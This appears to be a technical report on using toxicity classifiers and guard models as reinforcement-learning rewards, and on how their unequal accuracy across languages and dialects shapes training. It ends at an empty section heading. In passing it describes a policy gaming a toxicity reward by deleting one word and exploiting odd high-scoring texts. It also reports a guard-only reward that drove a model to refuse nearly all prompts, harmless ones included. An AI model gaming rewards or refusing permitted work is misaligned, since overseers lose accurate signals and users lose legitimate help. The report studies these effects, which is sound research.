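# Toxicity classifiers as reinforcement-learning rewards: unequal accuracy across languages and dialects

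## Toxicity classifiers, language varieties and reinforcement learning

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude, hateful or abusive, usually from 0 to 1. Websites use these scores to moderate comments, and some developers of language models use them as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving each text it writes a number and adjusting the model to raise that number. The same content can get very different scores in different languages. AlgorithmWatch, in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*, ran 198 phrases in English, French and German through Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. One harmless comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 0.05 in French, 0.30 in English and 0.71 in German.

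If the reward is one minus the score, the French version gets 0.95 and the German version 0.29. A model trained on this reward can learn to avoid the sentence in German but keep producing it in French. Classifiers can also score toxic text too low. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding that Perspective scored a Hindi insult at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, so the Hindi insult would get a reward of 0.90, almost as high as a harmless sentence.

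AlgorithmWatch's figures are several years old, and Google has retrained the classifier since. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) later found that German tweets still scored a median of 0.085 higher than their English translations. All of these figures describe a classifier alone. Few researchers have trained a multilingual model on such a reward and then checked the result in each language, so many claims about trained models are inferred from what is known about classifiers.

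### How a toxicity classifier is built

Developers train toxicity classifiers on comments that people have labelled. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, ran three public competitions on the data-science site Kaggle. Unitary's *detoxify 0.5.2* (2024) describes the labelling scheme, in which up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. A "toxic" comment was one somewhat likely to make the annotator leave the discussion. The labels therefore depend on how particular people reacted, and annotators who do not know a dialect may well react to its words as if they meant what they mean in their own dialect.

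The second ingredient is an encoder, a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers. Developers pretrain it on unlabelled text, for instance by deleting parts of a sentence and training the network to restore them. They then add a final layer that reduces the list to one number between 0 and 1, and adjust the whole network until its outputs are close to the human labels.

In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a toxicity classifier whose encoder reads raw bytes instead of a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, which should make it more robust to misspellings and mixed scripts. They pretrained it on equal parts multilingual web text and a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. The labelled set had 38 million records in 18 languages, with a few examples from others, and English heavily outweighed the rest.

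The meaning of a toxicity score is disputed. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 meant that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real stream of comments. This is less of a problem for moderators, who mostly pick a threshold, generally between 0.5 and 0.7 according to Nogara and colleagues, and treat everything above it as toxic. A reward that uses the raw score has no threshold, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.30 affects training, even though a moderator would treat both scores the same way.

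### Perspective, Detoxify and guard models

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free API, which lets other programs send in a text and get back a score. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. Perspective gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit content. It supports 18 languages, counting Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, as a separate language.

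Perspective was meant for people's comments on websites, and language-model developers adopted it later. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman described how Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to test their models and to remove toxic text from training data, but she did not mention rewards. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers on Perspective and sorted its uses into baseline comparisons, social-science measurement, data filtering and model evaluation. They had no separate category for rewards, so this use looks like a small part of the whole. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. This limit matters more for a reward than for a comment section, because a model would not be penalized for abuse further down in a long answer.

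Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a record for comparison. This archive cannot replace the classifier in reinforcement learning, however, because the model in training keeps writing new texts that need new scores. After the service closes, nobody outside Google will be able to repeat a training run that used Perspective as its reward.

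Open classifiers avoid that problem, since anyone can download them and keep a fixed version. The best known is Detoxify, which the London company Unitary trained on data from Jigsaw's Kaggle competitions. Its multilingual model covers English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. For the six languages other than English, the training data consists largely of translated English comments, which are a poor source of insults that exist only in Turkish or Russian. Detoxify also depends heavily on single words. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70% toxic, but only 0.05% without "stupid". A language model trained to lower this score could get almost the entire reward by removing one adjective.

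Guard models, a newer family of classifiers, are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe under a written policy that covers more than toxicity. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and answers. Its input contains the list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply. It outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories violated after "unsafe". Developers who want a graded score can use the probability the model assigns to that first word.

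The result differs from a toxicity score. Polite instructions for a burglary are unsafe without being toxic. A rude reply to a harmless question is toxic, but it falls under none of Llama Guard's six categories, which cover hate, slurs and encouragement of violence, as well as sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and crime. Other guard models define unsafe content differently. Qwen3Guard, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), lists insults and offensive language under "unethical acts" and adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe.

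Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, far more than Perspective or Detoxify, but its labelled data is concentrated in far fewer. Chinese and English make up nearly half of the 1.19 million training samples, and thirteen languages account for about 95%. The team machine-translated samples into 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the guard model therefore depends on the underlying language model's existing abilities and on transfer from languages with more labelled data.

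A preference reward model is a different thing again, although it often occupies the same place in training. Developers show people two answers to one prompt, ask which is better, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual formulation the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the difference between them matters, and "better" takes in helpfulness, accuracy and tone all at once. A toxicity classifier has no notion of a good answer. "I can't help with that" gets a near-perfect toxicity score whatever the question was, so a developer who uses a toxicity score as the reward usually needs something else to keep the answers useful.

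### Languages, dialects and mixed text

In this report, a language is a variety with its own name and usually its own written standard, such as German or Hindi. A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Researchers on toxicity classifiers have studied African American English (AAE) more than any other dialect. In AAE, "he be working" means that he works habitually, a distinction that standard English does not mark in the verb. A classifier trained mainly on standard English may score text as more toxic because it contains such forms, or because it contains words that are friendly inside the community and insulting outside it.

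Code-switching means mixing two or more languages in one text, often within a sentence, as Hinglish speakers do. It causes particular trouble for systems that identify the language before choosing a matching classifier. A low-resource language has little text or labelled data available for training. The number of speakers does not reliably show whether a language is low-resource. For example, Perspective covers Czech and Swedish but not Bengali or Swahili, which have far more speakers.

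Most multilingual classifiers rely on transfer. Developers pretrain one encoder on many languages so that sentences with similar meanings get similar internal representations, then train it mostly on English labels and expect what it learns to carry over to other languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) concludes that this works, but unevenly across scripts, dialects and languages with little pretraining text. The alternative is to translate everything into English and use an English classifier. The survey finds that this can be competitive, but that translation errors become classification errors, especially for dialect and mixed text. Translation can also distort comparisons between languages. *Aya Model* (2024) found that non-toxic English prompts counted as toxic more often after translation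 into German, Hindi, Korean or Portuguese. The prompts were halves of sentences, though, and the first half of a Korean sentence may not contain the same information as the first half of the English original.

### How the score changes the model

In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, not the written policy of a guard model. Training adjusts the model to increase a number called the reward, which here is computed wholly or partly from a toxicity score. One round of training goes as follows:

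1. The developer's program gives the policy a prompt.
2. The policy generates one or more answers. Because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities, the answers differ.
3. The classifier scores each answer, and the program converts the score into a reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected for that prompt. The difference is the advantage, and it can be positive or negative.
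5. The algorithm updates the policy. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage.

The program repeats this over many thousands of prompts. The policy gets one score for each answer as a whole, with no indication of which words lowered it, and features that tend to appear in high-scoring answers become more common.

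Left alone, the process can wreck a model, because a policy may find strange texts that score well and are useless. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π for the policy, π_ref for the original model, x for a prompt and y for an answer, training maximises

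average reward − β · KL, where KL = average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

both averages running over the policy's own answers. The number β sets the strength of the charge. Suppose the policy has become twice as likely as the original to give a certain answer. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, and with β at 0.05 that answer incurs a charge of about 0.035, small beside a reward that can vary between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, and it holds back good and bad changes alike.

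Much of the reinforcement learning on language models uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the prompt and the answer so far, and uses that prediction as the baseline. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in the direction set by the advantage, changing it further in that round does not improve the training objective.

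Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2024, keeps the limit and does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and their mean reward is the baseline. For answer i with reward r_i the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

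AlgorithmWatch's three scores can illustrate the formula. Suppose that in each language the policy writes four harmless answers to one prompt. One answer contains the gay man's sentence and gets the score AlgorithmWatch recorded. The other three get invented scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10. Each answer's reward is one minus its score.

| Language | Score of the sentence | Reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
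|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.760 | 0.272 | −1.73 |
| English | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.863 | 0.096 | −1.69 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.025 | +1.00 |

Training makes the sentence more likely in French and less likely in the other two languages. The German and English advantages are almost equal, although the German score is more than twice the English one. The German reward is 0.47 below its group's mean and the English reward only 0.16 below, but the formula divides each gap by the standard deviation of its own group, and the English rewards are much closer together. Training makes the English sentence less likely even though its score of 0.30 is well below any threshold a moderator would use, because the other three answers scored lower.

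## How a toxicity score is turned into a reward

The examples so far used the simplest reward, one minus the toxicity score:

r(y) = 1 − p(y),

where y is the text that the policy wrote and p(y) is the classifier's score for it. Developers also use other formulas, and their choice determines how far a classifier error moves the reward. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.55 and a toxic one 0.45. The harmless answer ends up a tenth of a point behind under one formula and twelve points behind under another.

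### Early English experiments with Perspective

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective to make OpenAI's English model GPT-2 large less toxic. It reversed Perspective's score so that 1 meant non-toxic. Its prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models.

The Quark algorithm works in rounds. The policy writes continuations of prompts, Perspective scores them, and the program adds them to a pool of earlier ones. The program sorts the pool by reward, cuts it into five equal groups, and puts a marker in front of each prompt to show which group its continuation is in. The policy then learns to write the texts that go with each marker, under a KL penalty. After training, users put the best group's marker in front of every prompt. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding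 0.1 to every score would not change the groups.

For each test prompt, Lu and colleagues took the most toxic of 25 continuations. The average Perspective score of these continuations fell from 0.527 for the original GPT-2 to 0.196 for Quark, compared with 0.218 for PPO. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% for GPT-2 to 3.5% for Quark. Perspective produced both these figures and the reward, so they mainly show that training raised the reward. They would look just as good if Perspective had been wrong about some kinds of text. The human ratings are better evidence. Raters found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. They found it less toxic than PPO's in 12% and more toxic in 12%, although Perspective had given Quark a slightly lower toxicity score.

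Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained the same model with PPO and compared two rewards. One was 1 − p for the whole text, which the policy received at the last token. The other gave a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in Perspective's score that the sentence caused:

r_j = p(sentences 1 to j−1) − p(sentences 1 to j).

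If the score is 0.10 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third, the second sentence gets a reward of −0.50 and the third gets +0.05. These rewards add up over a text to a constant minus the final score, so the two designs differ only in where they place the reward. If Perspective wrongly flags one word, the sentence reward puts most of the penalty on the sentence that contains it.

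The most toxic of four continuations scored 0.192 on average for GPT-2, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training with the sentence reward. The text was also more fluent with the sentence reward than with the whole-text reward. GPT-2's score before training is much lower here than in the Quark experiment, at least partly because the most toxic of four texts is usually less toxic than the most toxic of 25. Wu and colleagues capped each text at 48 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about long answers. Perspective again provided both the reward and the measure of toxicity.

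### Logits and yes/no rewards

Before a classifier outputs a probability, it computes unbounded numbers called logits, and a developer can use these directly. With two classes, toxic and non-toxic, the difference between the two logits is

z_non-toxic − z_toxic = log [(1 − p) / p].

The logit difference keeps changing where the probability flattens out, near 0 and 1. When a text's toxicity score falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the reward 1 − p rises by 0.009 and the logit difference by 2.3. With the logit reward, the policy therefore keeps gaining from lowering the scores of text that is already clean. The logit reward also magnifies small differences between languages. If harmless sentences typically score 0.001 in one language and 0.01 in another, a moderator would never notice, but the logit reward would be 2.3 points lower for the second language.

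Some code uses only one of the two logits as the reward. In *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, a post on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI, a student quotes a programming exercise that uses the "not hate" logit of a hate-speech classifier. This is weak evidence of how professional developers work. With this design, two texts can have the same toxicity score but different rewards, because the score is a probability that depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 1.0 for "not hate" and 1.2 for "hate" give a toxicity score of 0.55, and so do logits of 0.5 and 0.7, but the first text gets twice the reward of the second. Checking that a classifier's probabilities agree across languages therefore doesn't show that these rewards agree.

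The *trl documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, describes a similar exercise with PPO and a hate-speech classifier. The stated aim is to give toxic text a negative reward and other text a positive one. A logit can be used without conversion because it can be positive or negative, whereas 1 − p is never negative.

A yes/no reward goes the other way and discards all detail:

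r(y) = 1 if p(y) < τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is a threshold, such as the 0.5 to 0.7 that moderators generally use. A guard model that outputs labels gives a yes/no reward without any threshold on a score, because the developer only has to decide which labels count as safe.

### Guard-model probabilities

For a graded reward from a guard model, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used

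r(x, y) = p(safe) / [p(safe) + p(unsafe)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and the two probabilities are those that the guard model, Llama Guard 3, assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". The division is necessary because a language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. If "safe" has 0.36 and "unsafe" 0.44, the other 0.20 belongs to words that are no verdict at all, and the reward is 0.36/0.80 = 0.45. With 0.036 and 0.044 the reward would also be 0.45, although the guard model would then almost never give a valid verdict. The formula hides this kind of failure, so a developer who uses it in a language the guard model handles badly would need to check the two probabilities separately.

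Lee and colleagues used this reward only as a comparison for their own method, in which a model writes refusals, the guard model filters them, and the model trains on those that pass. They trained Alibaba's small model Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and a β of 0.04. They added a second reward of 0 or 1 for whether the model marked off its reasoning correctly. Their summary measure averages the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so lower is better. It fell from 48.2% to 37.0% with GRPO and to 29.7% with their own method, which took about a seventh as long as GRPO. Llama Guard 3 also judged the harmful answers in this test, so the GRPO result has the same circularity as the Perspective experiments. They did not report results by language.

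### Adding a helpfulness score: the Qwen3Guard experiment

None of these rewards measures whether an answer is useful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment on the consequences and one remedy. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and the judge was the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-4B-Gen. Like any guard model, the judge penalises more than toxicity.

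The team compared two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if the judge labelled both the reasoning and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. "Controversial" counted as not safe. The hybrid reward started from h, a helpfulness score by WorldPM-Helpsteer2, a preference reward model:

- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe;
- min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal;
- h in all other cases.

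An unsafe answer therefore gets at most −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal gets at most −5. The team did not state whether "controversial" counts as unsafe in this second formula.

The training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a collection of plain and disguised harmful requests. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since a group with equal rewards gives the policy no training signal. This left 13,700 samples with reasoning and 6,700 without. In a language where the judge labeled every answer safe, the same filter would remove every prompt. The team trained the model with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates per answer rather than per token.

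The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To avoid grading the policy with its own reward, the team measured safety with two other judges, the much larger Qwen3-235B and the guard model WildGuard. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. Arena-Hard measures how often GPT-4.1 rates the policy's answers above those of a reference model, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. All figures are percentages.

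| Mode | Reward | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None (original model) | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Direct | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| Direct | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning | None (original model) | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
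| Reasoning | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

The guard-only policy learned to refuse, as expected when every training prompt was harmful and a refusal gets the full reward of 1. The team reports one refusal rate for each model, without separating harmful from harmless prompts. If the policy's 96.6% rate covers the whole test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, it must have refused at least about 135 of the harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one.

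The hybrid policy refused less often than the original model, both with and without reasoning, and GPT-4.1 chose its answers more often. The team's summary gives WildGuard's safety figures of over 97%, but a second judge, Qwen3-235B, rated 13.5% of the direct answers and 16.6% of those with reasoning as unsafe. The policy's GPQA score in reasoning mode also fell by 4.7 points.

The team's account of the experiment omits the languages of the prompts and any results by language, so the experiment does not show that Qwen3Guard works as a reward in any particular language. The hybrid reward adds a second scoring model, which may be less accurate in some languages than in others.

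### One misranked pair under each design

The table below applies each formula to a pair of answers that the classifier puts in the wrong order, with a score of 0.55 for the harmless answer and 0.45 for the toxic one. For the guard model, we assume that it gives "unsafe" the same probabilities and applies that label above 0.5. For the hybrid, we assume that both answers have a helpfulness score of 2 and that neither is a refusal. The last column repeats the calculation for a much worse error, with scores of 0.95 for the harmless answer and 0.05 for the toxic one.

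| Design | Reward, harmless answer | Reward, toxic answer | Lead of the toxic answer | Lead with scores of 0.95 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Logit difference | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 5.89 |
| Yes/no, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes/no, threshold 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guard probability | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hybrid | −10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

No design puts the harmless answer ahead. The best result is a tie, at a threshold of 0.7, but that threshold would also let through a toxic answer with a score of 0.65. With 1 − p and the guard probability, the harmless answer trails by exactly the difference between the scores, so larger scoring errors put it further behind. The logit difference enlarges every error, by a factor of about four in the middle of the scale and far more near the ends.

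The yes/no reward and the hybrid treat a score of 0.55 the same as one of 0.95, so the position of the threshold is critical. With a threshold of 0.5, a yes/no reward treats harmless text in some dialect like any other harmless text if it typically scores 0.45, but like the worst abuse if it typically scores 0.55. The hybrid adds a large penalty that helpfulness cannot offset. Raising the helpfulness of the harmless answer from 2 to 8 leaves its reward at −10. A weighted sum of helpfulness and 1 − p would let helpfulness offset a false alarm, but it would also let helpfulness offset real abuse.

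The effect of a reward difference on the policy also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of only two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the better answer leads by 0.10 or 12. In a larger group, a single −10 among ordinary helpfulness scores greatly increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages.

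### Training in several languages

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no run that trained one policy in several languages with a toxicity classifier's or guard model's score as the reward. Two 2026 papers may contain such a run. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers training in 12 European languages and lists GRPO among the available methods, along with others that need no reward score. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built 1.8 million harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages and report that training on such data made models safer outside English. They used a guard model to judge the trained models' answers, which is different from using its score as a reward.

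Other recent work is related but does not use such a reward. *MrGuard* (2025) applies GRPO in several languages, but to train the guard model itself. *MPO* (2025) compares how strongly a model favours safe over unsafe answers in six languages, finds a much weaker preference in languages with fewer resources, and trains the model to close that gap. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) transfers a model's safe behaviour in English to its other languages. A partial precedent comes from a narrower task. Developers used a toxicity-based reward to train a system that rewrites toxic messages, and evaluated it in English and Russian.

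## Ranking, error rates and calibration: what unequal accuracy means

A classifier can be less accurate in one language than in another in three ways. It can be worse at ranking toxic texts above harmless ones, it can make more errors at a given threshold, or its scores can match the actual frequency of toxic texts less closely. The reward formula determines which of these matter. Quark used only the order of the scores, a yes/no reward depends on the errors at its threshold, and a reward of 1 − p, where p is the toxicity score, depends on the value of every score.

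### Three properties that can fail separately

The usual measure of ranking accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s_toxic > s_harmless) + ½ · P(s_toxic = s_harmless).

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. Suppose three toxic comments score 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, and three harmless ones score 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. There are nine ways to pair a toxic comment with a harmless one, and the toxic comment scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

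Error rates depend on a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that score above it, and the false-negative rate is the share of toxic texts that don't. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the example flags no harmless comment and misses one toxic comment in three. In a presentation on Perspective, Jigsaw gave a real example of a false positive, in which a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82.

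A classifier is calibrated if 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for every other score. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N texts into bins by the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the label it chose. A toxicity score of 0.1 is therefore a confidence of 0.9 in "harmless". Then

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

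where n_m is the number of texts in bin m, acc_m the share of them that the classifier labelled correctly, and conf_m their average confidence. If 150 texts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 82% are correct, and another 50 have 0.65 and 60%, the ECE is 0.75 × 0.13 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.11.

ECE has no sign, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. A classifier that scores German texts too high and Hindi texts too low can have the same ECE in both languages, although using it as a reward would penalize harmless speech in German and let abuse through in Hindi. The average score minus the share of toxic texts is a cruder measure, but it does show the direction of the error.

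The table gives four invented languages with 1,000 texts each, half of them toxic. Each of the last three rows differs from the reference in only one property. The error rates use a threshold of 0.5.

| Language | Scores | AUC | False positives | False negatives | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 500 texts at 0.1 (50 toxic), 500 at 0.9 (450 toxic) | 0.90 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Different ranking | 250 texts each at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 (0, 50, 200 and 250 toxic) | 0.95 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
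| Different error rates | 600 texts at 0.167 (100 toxic), 400 at 1 (all toxic) | 0.90 | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Different calibration | 500 texts at 0.3 (50 toxic), 500 at 0.7 (450 toxic) | 0.90 | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |

A language offset, a constant added to every score in one language, changes error rates and calibration but not the ranking within that language. Adding 0.2 to the scores of the six comments from the AUC example leaves the AUC at 0.89. At the threshold of 0.5, the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 33% and the false-negative rate falls from 33% to 0. The average score rises from 0.42 to 0.62. Half the comments are toxic, so the scores go from slightly too low on average to too high. The higher German scores that Nogara and colleagues found may be partly an offset, though a difference in medians does not show that every score moved by the same amount.

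Good ranking with bad calibration also occurs in practice. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective on 1,000 English tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election, which five people had labelled. Perspective's AUC was 0.899, but when it gave a tweet a score of about 0.7, the probability that most annotators would call the tweet toxic was only about 0.2. Recalibration reduced the average squared gap between score and label from 0.25 to 0.06 on held-out tweets, but did not improve ranking. Google has changed the classifier since. The AUC also depends on the sample, which had equal numbers of tweets from each band of scores, unlike a normal stream of tweets.

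They conclude that such scores usually rank texts sensibly, but that a text with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to be abusive. But if the reward is 1 − p, where p is the score, a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the reward by as much as a rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

### What the error rates mean in numbers

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 comments in each of two languages, and 100 in each language are toxic. In language A it catches 90% of the toxic comments and has a false-positive rate of 2%. In language B it catches 60% and has a false-positive rate of 8%.

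| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments caught | 90 | 60 |
| Toxic comments missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 18 | 72 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 45% |
| Share of all comments labelled correctly | 97.2% | 88.8% |

Most of the flags in language B are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 8%, because there are nine times as many harmless comments as toxic ones. With a yes/no reward, 72 harmless comments and 60 toxic ones would go unrewarded, while 40 toxic ones would be rewarded. The last row is also misleading, because a classifier that never flagged anything would label 90% of the comments correctly, more than this one does in language B.

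Many papers on guard models report F1, which combines the share of toxic texts caught and the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + harmless flagged + toxic missed).

F1 is 0.87 in language A and 0.52 in language B. But a classifier that caught only 35 of the 100 toxic comments and flagged nothing harmless would also get 0.52. So the same F1 can come from a reward that penalizes a lot of harmless speech or from one that misses most abuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open guard model, handles this better by reporting false positives and false negatives separately in its multilingual evaluation.

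### Base rates and the meaning of a score

Both languages in that example had the same base rate, the share of texts that are toxic. If the base rate changes, so does the meaning of a score. Bayes' rule shows what a Perspective score means outside the half-toxic dataset that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. With b for the base rate and s for the score,

P(toxic | s) = P(s | toxic) · b / [P(s | toxic) · b + P(s | harmless) · (1 − b)].

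In the half-toxic dataset, b and 1 − b are equal and cancel out. If a score of 0.7 is correct there, toxic texts must get that score 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as often as harmless texts do. Suppose this ratio stays the same in another stream of comments. The odds that a comment with this score is toxic are then

2.33 · b / (1 − b).

If 5% of texts are toxic, the odds are 2.33 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.123, or a probability of 11%. If 20% are toxic, the odds are 2.33 × 0.20/0.80 = 0.583, or a probability of 37%. By the same formula, the probability of 0.2 that Vidgen and colleagues found would fit a stream in which about 10% of tweets are toxic. It could also result from a difference in wording between election tweets and the classifier's training comments, which would change the ratio of 2.33. The ratio may well differ between languages for the same reason.

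The base rate also changes during training. If 20% of a policy's answers are toxic at the start and 1% at the end, the probability that an answer scoring 0.7 is toxic falls from 37% to about 2%, even if the classifier ranks texts as well as it did before.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

It seems natural to ask for a classifier that is calibrated in every language and also makes the same errors in every language. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is generally impossible when base rates differ. They considered three conditions for two groups:

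- Calibration holds within each group.
- Harmless cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Toxic cases have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote of "negative" and "positive" cases because their examples were crime, medicine and advertising. All three conditions can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only when one of these exceptions approximately applies.

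The core of the argument is short. In a calibrated classifier, the average score over all texts equals the base rate b. If toxic texts average t and harmless texts average h, then

b · t + (1 − b) · h = b, and so h = (1 − t) · b / (1 − b).

If toxic texts have the same average score t in both languages, and t is below 1, then calibration requires a higher average score h for harmless texts in the language with the higher base rate of toxicity. For example, if toxic texts average 0.6 in both languages, harmless texts must average 0.02 where 5% of texts are toxic and 0.10 where 20% are. With a reward of 1 − p, calibration itself therefore creates a gap in the average reward for harmless speech, which receives 0.98 in the first language and 0.90 in the second.

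Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for decisions made at a threshold. Her case was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova showed that they had to occur together, because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data had reoffended. The quantities obey

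FPR = [b / (1 − b)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates and PPV is the share of flags that are right. Language A above has a base rate of 10%, a PPV of 83% and an FNR of 10%, which gives its FPR of 2%. If another language had a base rate of 20% and the same PPV and FNR, its FPR would be 4.5%. Harmless comments there would get flagged more than twice as often, although each flag would be just as reliable.

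A gap in false-positive rates between two languages is not enough to show that the classifier is worse at telling toxic from harmless text in one of them. Researchers also need to report the base rates, because PPV, F1 and calibration depend on them. The AUC and the false-positive and false-negative rates do not change with the base rate, as long as the kinds of toxic and harmless text stay the same.

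Because of the theorem, developers must also choose what to equalise across languages. For a reward, equal treatment of harmless text seems the better choice, since training uses the score to update the policy and nobody reads it as a probability. A moderator who wants flags to be equally trustworthy in every language has a reason to choose differently. But the theorem does not justify a gap on a test set that contains the same comments in every language, because the base rates there are equal if the translations are faithful.

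### How well calibrated guard models are

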